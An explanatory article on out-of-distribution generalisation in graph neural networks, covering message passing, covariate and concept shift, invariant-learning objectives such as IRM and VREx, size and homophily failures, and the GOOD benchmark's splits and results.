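# Out-of-distribution generalisation for graph neural networks: benchmarks, invariant learning and fairness

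## What are graph neural networks and distribution shifts?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consist of objects and the links between them. In a molecule, the objects are atoms and the links are chemical bonds, and a GNN might predict whether the molecule stops a virus from replicating. In a citation network, the objects are papers, and a GNN might sort them by subject. GNNs are also commonly used for social networks, road traffic and recommendation systems.

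Most work on GNNs assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data, but this is often not the case. For example, a chemist may train a model on small molecules and apply it to large ones, or a library may train one on older papers and apply it to this year's. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD generalisation is a model's ability to stay accurate on OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists financial analysis, criminal justice and medical detection among the high-stakes uses that need it.

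### Message passing

Two matrices describe a graph. Each row of the feature matrix X holds numbers that encode one node's properties, such as the element of an atom or the words in a paper. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes the graph as G = (A, X), where A is N × N and X is N × F for N nodes with F features each.

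A GNN keeps a representation of every node, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features, and repeatedly updates it from the representations of the neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme of this kind, which they named message passing. Write h(v) for the representation of node v and e(v,w) for the features of the link between v and w. One step is then

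m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over the neighbours w of v

new h(v) = U(h(v), m(v))

The function M computes a message from each neighbour of node v, and m(v) is the sum of these messages. The function U then combines m(v) with the node's current representation. Training adjusts both functions.

A graph of four nodes is small enough to do by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and node 4 has a single link, to node 3. Each node has one feature, and the starting values are 1, 0, 2 and 4. Let the message from a neighbour be the neighbour's current value, and let the update add half of the summed messages to the node's own value. (A real GNN works with long lists of numbers and learns its weights. The one-half stands in for them.)

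| Node | Row of A | Neighbours | Starting value | Sum of messages | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 2, 3 | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 | 1, 3 | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

After this step, node 1's value does not yet depend on node 4, which is two links away. In a second step, node 1 receives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 and moves from 2 to 5. If node 4 had started at 0, node 3 would have been at 2.5 after the first step, and node 1 would have ended at 4 instead of 5. In general, k steps let a node's representation depend on everything within k links (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023, *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*).

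The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used GNN from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), fits the same scheme. In Gilmer and colleagues' formulation, its message is the neighbour's value divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts. Node 4 has one link and node 3 has three, so the message between them is divided by √3, about 1.7. Because the message depends on link counts, the same features can yield different representations in a denser network.

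### Node-level and graph-level tasks

In a node-level task, the model predicts a label for each node, such as the subject of each paper, by applying a classifier to the node's final representation. In a graph-level task, it predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. This requires an extra operation, the readout, which combines all the node representations into one and must give the same result whatever order the nodes come in. Edge-level tasks also exist, such as predicting whether two people will become friends.

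The simplest readouts are the sum, mean and maximum, which give 13, 3.25 and 5 in the four-node example after one step. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) ranks these operations by how much information they preserve about a collection of values. The sum can capture the full collection, the mean captures only the proportions, and the maximum does not reflect how often a value occurs. Two separate copies of the four-node graph, taken as one graph, have a sum of 26 but the same mean and maximum. A model with a sum readout is therefore sensitive to graph size, while a model with a mean readout may not be, which matters when test graphs are larger than training graphs.

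Graph-level data consist of separate samples, as in the usual statistical setting. A dataset contains thousands of molecules, and the prediction for one does not depend on the others. Within a single network, however, the prediction for one node can depend on the features of other nodes. *Semi-Supervised Classification on Non-Sparse Graphs Using Low-Rank Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) contrasts ordinary supervised learning, which maps one feature vector to one output, with a GCN, which maps the full feature matrix to the complete matrix of outputs and has labels for only a few of the rows. Suppose that node 1 in the example has a training label and node 4 is a test node. The feature of node 4 still affects the training loss, because it affects the value of node 1 after two steps.

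This mixing is a large part of why GNNs work. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN classified 79.8% of nodes correctly, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignores the links. But mixing also means that the nodes are not independent samples. Their labels depend on one another too, since papers that cite each other tend to share a subject. Strictly speaking, a graph with a million nodes is a single sample. Most methods for coping with shifted data assume independent samples, which is why, according to Zhang and colleagues, researchers cannot simply apply them to graphs.

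### Covariate shift and concept shift

From here on let X stand for the whole input, links included, and Y for the label. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X)

and either factor can differ between training and test. Under covariate shift P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same: the model meets unfamiliar inputs, but the right answer for any particular input is what it always was. Under concept shift P(Y | X) changes, so the same input, or some feature of it, now goes with different labels.

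Coloured handwritten digits illustrate the difference between covariate and concept shift, because colour is irrelevant to which digit someone wrote. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of shifted graph datasets, builds both shifts from the same images, after converting each image into a graph. For covariate shift, it uses seven colours, with the training digits in the first five and the test digits only in the seventh. The test colour is unfamiliar, but the correct label for each digit is unchanged. For concept shift, it uses ten colours, each of which appears mostly with one digit in training. In the test data, colour and digit have no relation, so a model that has learned to predict the digit from its colour will be wrong most of the time.

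Covariate shift and concept shift are rarely cleanly separated in real data. Gui and colleagues point out that tying colours to labels also changes how often each coloured shape occurs, so this kind of concept shift always changes P(X) too. Zhang and colleagues use "concept shift" more broadly, to include a change in P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class. On graphs, the change can be in the node features, the pattern of links or the number of nodes, and Li and colleagues note that several of these can change at once.

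Li and colleagues define the goal of out-of-distribution generalisation as finding the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the test distribution, which is unknown during training. (If some test data are available beforehand, the problem becomes adaptation, which is easier and has its own methods.) This goal is unattainable as stated, because any predictor will fail on some possible test distribution. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays the same between the training and test data.

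### Environments and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) begins with the example of classifying pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so a network that learns to label green landscapes "cow" has a low training error but fails on a cow at the beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes elsewhere.

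A learner cannot distinguish an animal from its background using a single set of pictures, but it can by comparing two sets. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows is strong but unstable, so a learner that sees the two sets separately has reason to discard it. Each set is an environment, a group of data that share one distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that researchers usually lose this information by shuffling data from different sources before splitting it into training and test sets. For graphs, an environment might be the molecules in one size range or the papers from one year. The counterpart of the animal's shape is an invariant subgraph, a part of the graph that determines the label in every environment.

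Their test problem is a two-class version of the coloured digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each digit is red or green. Red goes with label 1 and green with label 0 in 80% of the images in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment.

So shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while colour is more accurate than that in training and far less accurate in the test. We can calculate the concept shift with Bayes' rule. A red 7 has label 1 with probability 92% in the first training environment, 96% in the second and 25% in the test environment. If the colour is hidden, the probability is 75% in all three.

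### What each training objective rewards

Let R₁, …, Rₘ be a model's average losses in m training environments. Four objectives turn these numbers into something to minimise.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training examples. With environments of equal size this is

(R₁ + … + Rₘ) / m

ERM rewards any feature that lowers the average, stable or not.

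GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss in the worst environment:

max(R₁, …, Rₘ)

GroupDRO trains the model to improve only on the group where it currently does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on classifying celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, and GroupDRO with standard settings also reached 41.1% on the worst group. The network was large enough to fit every training example, so even its worst group's training loss was already close to zero and GroupDRO had almost nothing left to reduce. GroupDRO reached 86.7% on the worst group only after a much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the network from memorising the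 training set.

VREx, or variance risk extrapolation, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) and penalises differences between the environments:

β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + (R₁ + … + Rₘ)

It rewards equal losses, even if that means a higher loss in the easiest environment. The weight β sets how strongly it does so, and with β = 0 it reduces to ERM.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it. It minimises the summed loss subject to a constraint:

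min (R₁ + … + Rₘ), where w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment

IRM trains a model to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. This sets a constraint for each environment, and each constraint contains an optimisation problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. They multiply the model's output by a number fixed at 1 and measure the slope of each environment's loss with respect to that number. The slope is nonzero if rescaling the output would lower the loss in that environment. The penalty for each environment is the square of its slope times a weight λ.

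IRM and VREx can favour different features. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a target Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and a third variable X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments, while the best coefficient for X₂ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. IRM therefore favours X₁, which is correct because X₂ is an effect of Y and an intervention could set it to anything. But using X₁ as the prediction gives a squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while using X₂ gives 1 in both. Because VREx penalises variance in the loss across environments, its penalty is positive for X₁ and zero for X₂.

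*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that VREx cannot distinguish an inherently noisier environment from one that the model has fitted badly, and that it did poorly on simulated data of this type. VREx did better than IRM on variants of the coloured digits where the mix of digits or of shades also differed between the training environments. Neither objective is safer in general, so choosing between them requires a guess about how the environments differ.

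Three more general methods recur in the graph literature. DANN, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), trains features to predict the label while making it hard for a second classifier to identify the environment from them. *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds a loss term that penalises differences between the covariances of the features in different environments. Mixup, from *mixup* (2017), trains the model on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, which encourages predictions to change linearly between training examples. DANN and Deep CORAL both align features across environments, which is known to cause errors when class proportions differ between environments, because a model whose features look the same in every environment predicts each class at the same rate in every environment.

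### A colour rule against a shape rule

The two-class coloured digits are simple enough that we can score two prediction rules on them by hand. The colour rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green. The shape rule predicts 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest. Each wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and each correct one has a loss of 0, so the average loss is the error rate.

| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
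|---|---|---|
| Loss in training environment 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Loss in training environment 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| ERM (average) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GroupDRO (worst) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| VREx with β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.90 | 0.25 |

ERM selects the colour rule because 0.15 is less than 0.25. GroupDRO does too, since the colour rule has the lower loss even in the environment where colour is least reliable. For VREx, the colour rule has a summed loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, which gives a total of 0.30 + 0.0025β. The shape rule has a summed loss of 0.50 and a variance of zero, so its total is 0.50. VREx therefore selects the shape rule once β exceeds 80. With a smaller β, it makes the same mistake as ERM.

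IRM needs a loss that scores probabilities. With such a loss, the best estimate that a red digit has label 1 is 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both, while one based on shape is, because its best estimate is 75% in each. If the loss only counts errors, "red means 1" is the best colour rule in both environments, so IRM's constraint does not rule out colour.

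Trained networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In the 2019 experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given greyscale digits scored 73.0% in the test, where the maximum for any rule that ignores colour is 75%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports test accuracies of 68.7% for VREx and 22.3% for the worst-environment objective that GroupDRO uses.

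Tuning settings such as the penalty weight on data from the test environment helped produce these successes. The same 2020 paper also ran VREx in DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, where it selected models using only held-out data from the training environments. On coloured digits ERM then scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and VREx 52.1%, and the three also scored about the same on the suite's photograph datasets. The losses in the table suggest why. On held-out data from the two training environments, the colour rule is right 85% of the time and the shape rule 75%, so choosing the model with the best validation score will select one that uses colour.

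## Why do graph neural networks fail on unfamiliar graphs?

A model that fails on the coloured digits has relied on a misleading feature, but a GNN can fail even when no feature is misleading, because of how it computes. If test graphs have more links per node than the training graphs, or if linked nodes share labels less often, message passing produces numbers unlike those the functions M and U were trained on.

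### Sums, averages and degree

The degree of a node is its number of links. Suppose every node has the single feature 1 and a GNN sums over neighbours, so the first sum at each node is its degree. In a random graph where any two nodes share a link with probability 0.3, a node has about 15 neighbours if the graph has 50 nodes and about 45 if it has 150. A second round of summing raises these values to roughly 15² = 225 and 45² = 2,025. A sum readout gives about 11,000 for the small graph and 304,000 for the large one, although the large graph has only three times as many nodes.

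A GNN's output on inputs outside its training range depends on its building blocks. Most GNNs contain small networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the output of a ReLU network becomes almost exactly linear soon after the input leaves the training range, and they proved this for very wide two-layer networks. If the true function is curved, the prediction drifts away from it. For example, if a network learns to square numbers up to 15 and then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at 15, it predicts 1,125 for the square of 45 instead of 2,025.

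Averaging over neighbours avoids this growth, since a mean depends only on proportions. For the same reason, a GNN that only averages cannot count links in a graph whose nodes all have the same feature.

Whether to sum or average node values depends on which graphs of different sizes should count as equivalent. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model transfers across sizes when it gives equivalent inputs the same output and nearby inputs similar outputs. The earlier four-node graph has a sum of 13 and a mean of 3.25. Adding a second copy of the graph doubles the sum but leaves the mean unchanged. Adding an unlinked fifth node with value 0 instead lowers the mean to 2.6 but leaves the sum unchanged. The mean therefore suits labels that depend on proportions, and the sum suits labels that depend on totals.

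### Models that fit small graphs and fail on large ones

A GNN can count links perfectly in its training graphs and still miscount them in other graphs. Suppose a one-layer GNN computes a + b × degree for each node and adds up the results. The correct weights are a = 0 and b = 0.5, because each link adds 1 to the degree of two nodes. If all the training graphs are rings, every node has degree 2 and a graph with n nodes has n links. The GNN then outputs n(a + 2b), so any weights with a + 2b = 1 fit every ring exactly.

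| a | b | Ring of 1,000 nodes (1,000 links) | Ten nodes, all linked to each other (45 links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

All three models give the correct answer for a ring of any size, but two of them give the wrong answer for a graph of ten nodes. The errors come from the change in degree, not the number of nodes. The usual penalty on squared weights does not help, since it favours the weights in the second row. Gradient descent does not help either. On rings it always changes a and b in the ratio 1 to 2, so it can reach the correct weights only from starting points on one particular line, and a random start has probability zero of lying on that line. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that a one-layer GNN trained to count links on insufficiently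 varied graphs ends at a wrong solution with probability 1.

Their general argument uses the d-pattern of a node, which records everything that d rounds of message passing can reveal about it. If all nodes have the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern is its degree together with the degrees of its neighbours. A d-layer GNN always gives the same output to nodes with the same d-pattern, and a GNN with d + 2 layers can assign any chosen value to each d-pattern in a finite set.

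Suppose that some d-layer GNN solves a task on graphs of every size, and that every large graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Then there is a GNN with at most d + 3 layers that makes no errors on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every large one. This can happen because the training loss does not constrain the GNN's output for the new patterns.

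The theorem proves only that such solutions exist. To test whether training reaches them, Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs with the output of a GNN with fixed random weights, then trained a second GNN to reproduce the labels, so a solution that works for all sizes was guaranteed to exist. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and a link probability of 0.3. On graphs of up to 150 nodes, the error grew with size when the link probability stayed at 0.3. It grew much less when they lowered the probability to keep the average degree constant. On graphs of 100 nodes, the error was smallest at a link probability of 0.15, which gives an average degree of about 15, close to that of the training graphs.

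They also trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on held-out small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. In a dataset of social networks from the music service Deezer, where small and large graphs had almost no patterns in common, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 41.1%. But the change in accuracy was only loosely related to how similar the patterns were. In two biological datasets, small and large graphs shared patterns to about the same degree, yet accuracy fell by almost 10 points on one (NCI1) and rose by 5 on the other (D&D).

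Later experiments suggest that performance on larger graphs also depends on the task and on how many links each node has (its degree). *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models of processes that unfold over time on networks of 64 nodes and tested them on up to 8,192. Errors stayed flat or grew slowly when nodes had fairly similar degrees, but grew noticeably when a few hubs had very many links. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic graphs, models trained on 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% when they assigned nodes to communities in graphs of up to 700 nodes. When the task was to count the triangles in a whole graph, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums over neighbours, succeeded at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs.

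### Representations that do not depend on size

One response is to describe a graph only by quantities that stay the same as it grows. *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) uses subgraph densities for every possible pattern of k nodes, where k is a small number. A pattern's density is the number of times it occurs in the graph divided by the number of times it could occur. In a random graph with link probability 0.5, three nodes form a triangle with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The expected number of triangles is 10,270 in a graph of 80 nodes and about 55,950 in a graph of 140, but the expected density is 0.125 in both.

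Their guarantee needs several assumptions:

- A fixed rule, called a graphon, gives the probability of a link between any two types of node, and it is the same for small and large graphs.
- The label depends on this rule and on random noise, and not on the size of the graph.
- The environment does not affect the node features. (For cases where it does, they add a penalty that pushes the model to ignore features unless they improve the training loss.)
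- The patterns are much smaller than the graphs.

The last assumption has a drawback, because small patterns provide less information about a graph. The guarantee is also weak for graphs of realistic size. The bound on the probability that two densities differ by more than ε contains the term exp(−ε²N/8k²) for a graph of N nodes. For ε = 0.1, k = 3 and graphs of 80 and 140 nodes, the bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the probability.

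The method still worked in their experiments. The first task was to tell whether a random graph had a link probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with 80 nodes in training and 140 in the test. GIN fell from 100% accuracy to 64%, while the density-based models stayed at 100%. Averaging in GIN's readout did not help (63%), presumably because GIN still summed over neighbours. IRM did not help either, scoring 66% when the training data had two graph sizes. But this task is ideal for density-based models, since the label is itself a density. A harder task was to identify people with schizophrenia from brain-scan graphs, with about 40% of the nodes removed from the healthy controls' graphs in the test data. GIN fell from 74% to 36%, while the simplest density model scored 72% both with and without the removal.

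The graphon assumption excludes many real graphs. If the link probability is fixed, degrees grow in proportion to the number of nodes, but a carbon atom forms at most four bonds however large its molecule is. The density of links in molecules therefore changes with size. For example, a chain of n atoms has n − 1 bonds among n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its density is 2/n, which falls from 0.2 for 10 atoms to 0.02 for 100.

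### When neighbours stop sharing labels

Averaging helps in a citation network because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily. The opposite, where linked nodes mostly have different labels, is heterophily. A node's local homophily is the proportion of its neighbours that have its label.

Suppose each node belongs to class A or class B, and its feature is +1 for A or −1 for B, plus random noise with variance 1. A GNN averages the features of each node's neighbours. If a share s of a class A node's neighbours are also in class A, the average is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, plus noise that shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. A model trained where s is high learns to predict A when the average is positive. The table gives the model's accuracy on class A nodes with ten neighbours.

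| Neighbours with the same label | Average without noise | Accuracy of the GNN | Accuracy using only the node's own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 99% | 84% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 2 of 10 | −0.6 | 3% | 84% |

Averaging removes noise, which makes the model more accurate than a feature-only classifier in the first row and much less accurate in the last. More neighbours make the problem worse. When 8 of 40 share the node's label, the model is right less than once in 10,000 times. Including the node's own feature barely helps, because it only moves the average from −0.6 to −0.45.

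This is a concept shift, because the same average now goes with the opposite label. It arises in networks that mix homophilic and heterophilic nodes. Heterophily alone would not cause it, because if every training node had s = 0.2, the model would learn the reverse rule and do well. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of node in all four real networks they examined. They trained a GCN only on nodes of the majority kind and tested it on the minority. On PubMed, a homophilic citation network, accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 89.2% on a random split. A network that ignored the links scored 68.4%. On ogbn-arxiv, another citation network, the GCN fell from 73.0% to 34.9%, but ignoring the links gave only 33.2%, so the links were not the whole problem there.

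Mao and colleagues concluded that GNNs do worse on whichever kind of node is in the minority. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) similarly found that accuracy falls as a node's local homophily departs from the network average. A later preregistered study, *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026), partly contradicts these findings. It tested six GNNs on five datasets and found that heterophilic nodes tended to be harder even where they were the majority. On Amazon-ratings, a mostly heterophilic product network, every model did better on the rare homophilic nodes than on the test set as a whole. Rewiring links to make nodes more homophilic also improved accuracy, even where homophilic nodes were rare.

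Ness and colleagues also tested whether averaging destroys the information needed to classify the rare nodes. They froze each trained GNN and retrained only its last layer, using GroupDRO with nodes grouped by local homophily. In 8 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with a clear result, this recovered more than 70% of the improvement that came from retraining the whole network. Retraining a slightly larger part that does not use the links recovered that much in 13 of the 17. Much of the information evidently survives averaging in real graphs, where nodes have many features, unlike those in the example. The method is limited as a remedy because grouping nodes by homophily requires their neighbours' labels.

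### Shortest paths at any size

For some tasks a GNN can provably work on graphs of any size. The best-studied is finding the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node, where each link has a length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. In each step, every node v takes the smallest value on offer from itself and its neighbours:

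new d(v) = min(d(u) + length of the link from u to v)

Here u can also be v itself, with a link of length 0. Suppose the source has links of length 2 to A and 7 to B, and A has a link of length 3 to B. After one step, A's distance from the source is 2 and B's is 7. After two steps, B's distance is min(7, 2 + 3) = 5. After K steps, each node has its shortest distance from the source over paths of at most K links.

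The shortest-path update is message passing with a minimum in place of the sum. The message from neighbour u is d(u) + length, which is u's distance from the source plus the length of the connecting edge. Xu and colleagues argue that GNNs that take a minimum can handle larger graphs because this message is linear. The ReLU networks inside them only have to learn a linear function, which they can extend correctly beyond the training range. A GNN that sums over neighbours would have to learn the minimum itself, which is not linear.

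A suitable architecture can still learn a wrong solution that fits its training data. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) exclude such solutions through their choice of loss and training set. The loss is the average error plus a constant η times the number of nonzero weights. The training set contains a few small graphs, mostly chains, with carefully chosen link lengths.

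The proof first shows that a GNN with L layers, each containing networks of m layers, can carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford exactly with mL + mK + K nonzero weights. The training graphs are chosen so that no GNN with fewer nonzero weights can fit them. A model that minimises the loss must therefore have exactly this many, so it has no spare weights with which to behave differently on unfamiliar graphs. The varied link lengths then fix the values of the nonzero weights, up to rescalings that cancel out.

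The guarantee covers every graph with non-negative link lengths, provided the starting "very large number" exceeds the sum of those lengths. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, where ε is less than η and η is small enough, every predicted K-step distance is within a fraction Mε of the true one. M is the number of nodes in the training set with a finite starting or intermediate distance. For example, if Mε = 0.01 and the true distance is 50, the prediction is between 49.5 and 50.5.

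Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of nonzero weights, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained models on two steps of Bellman–Ford and tested them on a set that included graphs of up to 200 nodes. The error relative to the true distances was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. On sparse random graphs, neither model got worse as the graphs grew from 100 to 1,000 nodes, which suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the success. The penalty mattered more when they applied the model three times in a row to compute six steps: at 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it.

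*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training set to K + 1 chains and proved a similar guarantee with a penalty that gradient descent can use. It also extended the theory to other algorithms, including a version of PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network by importance. The general proof requires a finite training set in which every possible graph has a close match. Such a set exists for GNNs that take a mean, minimum or maximum. The proof does not cover plain sums when degrees are unlimited, because no finite set of examples comes close to every degree. Neither paper proves that gradient descent always reaches a low enough loss.

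These guarantees do not carry over to most chemical or social labels. Researchers know an exact procedure for shortest paths, so they can build its one nonlinear step into the network. Similarly, when predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, Xu and colleagues supplied the nonlinear part of the force law as an input feature, and their GNN then generalised better to unfamiliar masses and distances. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a molecule is toxic or which subject a paper belongs to. The shortest-path guarantees also rely on training graphs designed to rule out every wrong solution, with error-free labels computed by the algorithm. Chemical datasets are limited to molecules that laboratories have measured, and the measurements contain noise.

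The rule for shortest paths is the same in every graph, so moving to a larger graph is only a covariate shift. A low training loss guarantees much less when the relation between features and labels can change. On the two-class coloured digits, for example, the colour rule is simpler than the shape rule and has a lower training loss, so minimising the loss with a penalty on complexity would still select the colour rule.

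## How is performance on shifted graphs measured?

Benchmarks for OOD generalisation divide a dataset by some property, such as molecule size or publication year, so that the test graphs differ from the training graphs in a known way. A random split cannot reveal failures under distribution shift, because it gives the training and test data the same distribution. The measured loss in accuracy depends on the model, on where the benchmark's designers split the data, and on how they choose which trained model to test.

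### Three splits from one dataset

GOOD, the 2022 benchmark that includes the coloured-digit graphs, contains 11 datasets, six with graph-level tasks and five with node-level tasks. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) still described it as the most comprehensive benchmark of its kind. For each dataset, Gui and colleagues chose one or two domains, properties they assume do not determine the label. In one dataset of 41,127 molecules, the task is to predict which molecules stop HIV from replicating, and the domains are the number of atoms and the scaffold (the molecule's core of rings and linkers). In Arxiv, a citation network of computer science papers, the domains are publication year and node degree. The benchmark has 17 domain choices across all datasets, each with three splits, for a total of 51 splits.

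A small example shows how one domain can produce all three. Suppose there are 1,000 molecules, half small and half large, and half of each size are active. The table shows them split into a training set and a test set of 500 each.

| Molecules | No shift: training / test | Covariate: training / test | Concept: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, active | 125 / 125 | 250 / 0 | 225 / 25 |
| Small, inactive | 125 / 125 | 250 / 0 | 25 / 225 |
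| Large, active | 125 / 125 | 0 / 250 | 25 / 225 |
| Large, inactive | 125 / 125 | 0 / 250 | 225 / 25 |

The no-shift split is random. The covariate split divides the molecules by size, so the model trains on small molecules and is tested only on large ones. The concept split includes both sizes in both sets but changes how size relates to the label, so that 90% of the small molecules are active in the training set and only 10% in the test set.

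As with the coloured digits, the concept split also shifts the inputs. Each set still has 250 small molecules and 250 active ones, but the mix of molecules differs. Suppose that a molecule is active exactly when it contains a certain ring. Small molecules with that ring then make up 45% of the training set and 5% of the test set. Any particular molecule has the same correct label in both sets, because the ring still determines it. GOOD's concept splits are therefore covariate shifts for the molecule as a whole, and concept shifts only in the relation between the label and the chosen domain.

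To build concept splits from real data, Gui and colleagues scan the dataset and admit each graph to the training set with a probability that depends on its domain and label, then repeat the process for the other sets. If a task has dozens of classes or a numerical label, they first sort the labels into two groups, high and low. For every shifted split, they also set aside some data from the training side for an ID validation set and an ID test set, and some shifted data for an OOD validation set. The covariate split of the HIV molecules by size, for example, has 26,169 molecules for training, 4,112 in each ID set, 2,773 for OOD validation and 3,961 for the OOD test.

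### How much accuracy ordinary training loses

The table below gives some of GOOD's average scores for ERM. The HIV scores are AUROC, the probability (as a percentage) that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 50. The other scores are percentages of correct predictions. Motif is an artificial dataset in which each graph joins a base, such as a tree or a wheel, to a small shape, such as a house, that alone determines the label.

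| Dataset and domain | Random split | Covariate: ID | Covariate: OOD | Concept: ID | Concept: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, size | 80.86 | 83.72 | 59.94 | 88.05 | 63.26 |
| HIV, scaffold | 80.86 | 82.79 | 69.58 | 84.22 | 72.33 |
| Motif, size | 92.09 | 92.28 | 51.74 | 91.73 | 70.75 |
| Digits, colour | 77.30 | 77.96 | 28.60 | 90.00 | 42.87 |
| Arxiv, time | 73.02 | 72.69 | 71.08 | 74.76 | 67.32 |
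| Arxiv, degree | 72.99 | 77.47 | 58.91 | 75.27 | 62.99 |

ERM loses accuracy on every split, but the size of the loss varies widely. On Motif it loses more than 40 points under covariate shift by size, although the shapes that determine the label are the same and only the bases are larger. On Arxiv it loses 1.6 points when the test papers come from other years and 18.6 points when they come from another range of node degrees.

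Performance on citation networks can fall further over time than it does in GOOD. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, trained a range of graph models on arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier and tested them on papers from 2017 or later. Every model lost at least 9.61 points. Their inputs and models differ from GOOD's, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap of several years between training and test papers probably explains much of the difference.

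The fall from the ID score to the OOD score can also overstate the effect of the shift. In the concept split of the digits, colour predicts the digit in the ID test data as well as in training, which raises ERM's ID score to 90.00. ERM loses 34 points instead of 47 if its OOD score is compared with its score on the random split, where colour doesn't help. On Arxiv by degree, ERM scores 77.47 on the ID papers and 72.99 on a random sample, which suggests that papers in the training range are easier to classify than the average paper. If so, part of the 18.6-point fall is due to harder test papers, and even a model trained on such papers might do worse on them.

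### Choosing which model to keep

A copy of a GNN saved partway through training may generalise better than the final one. Gui and colleagues therefore report results for two copies, the one that scores best on ID validation data and the one that scores best on OOD validation data. The OOD scores in the table above all come from copies chosen on OOD validation data.

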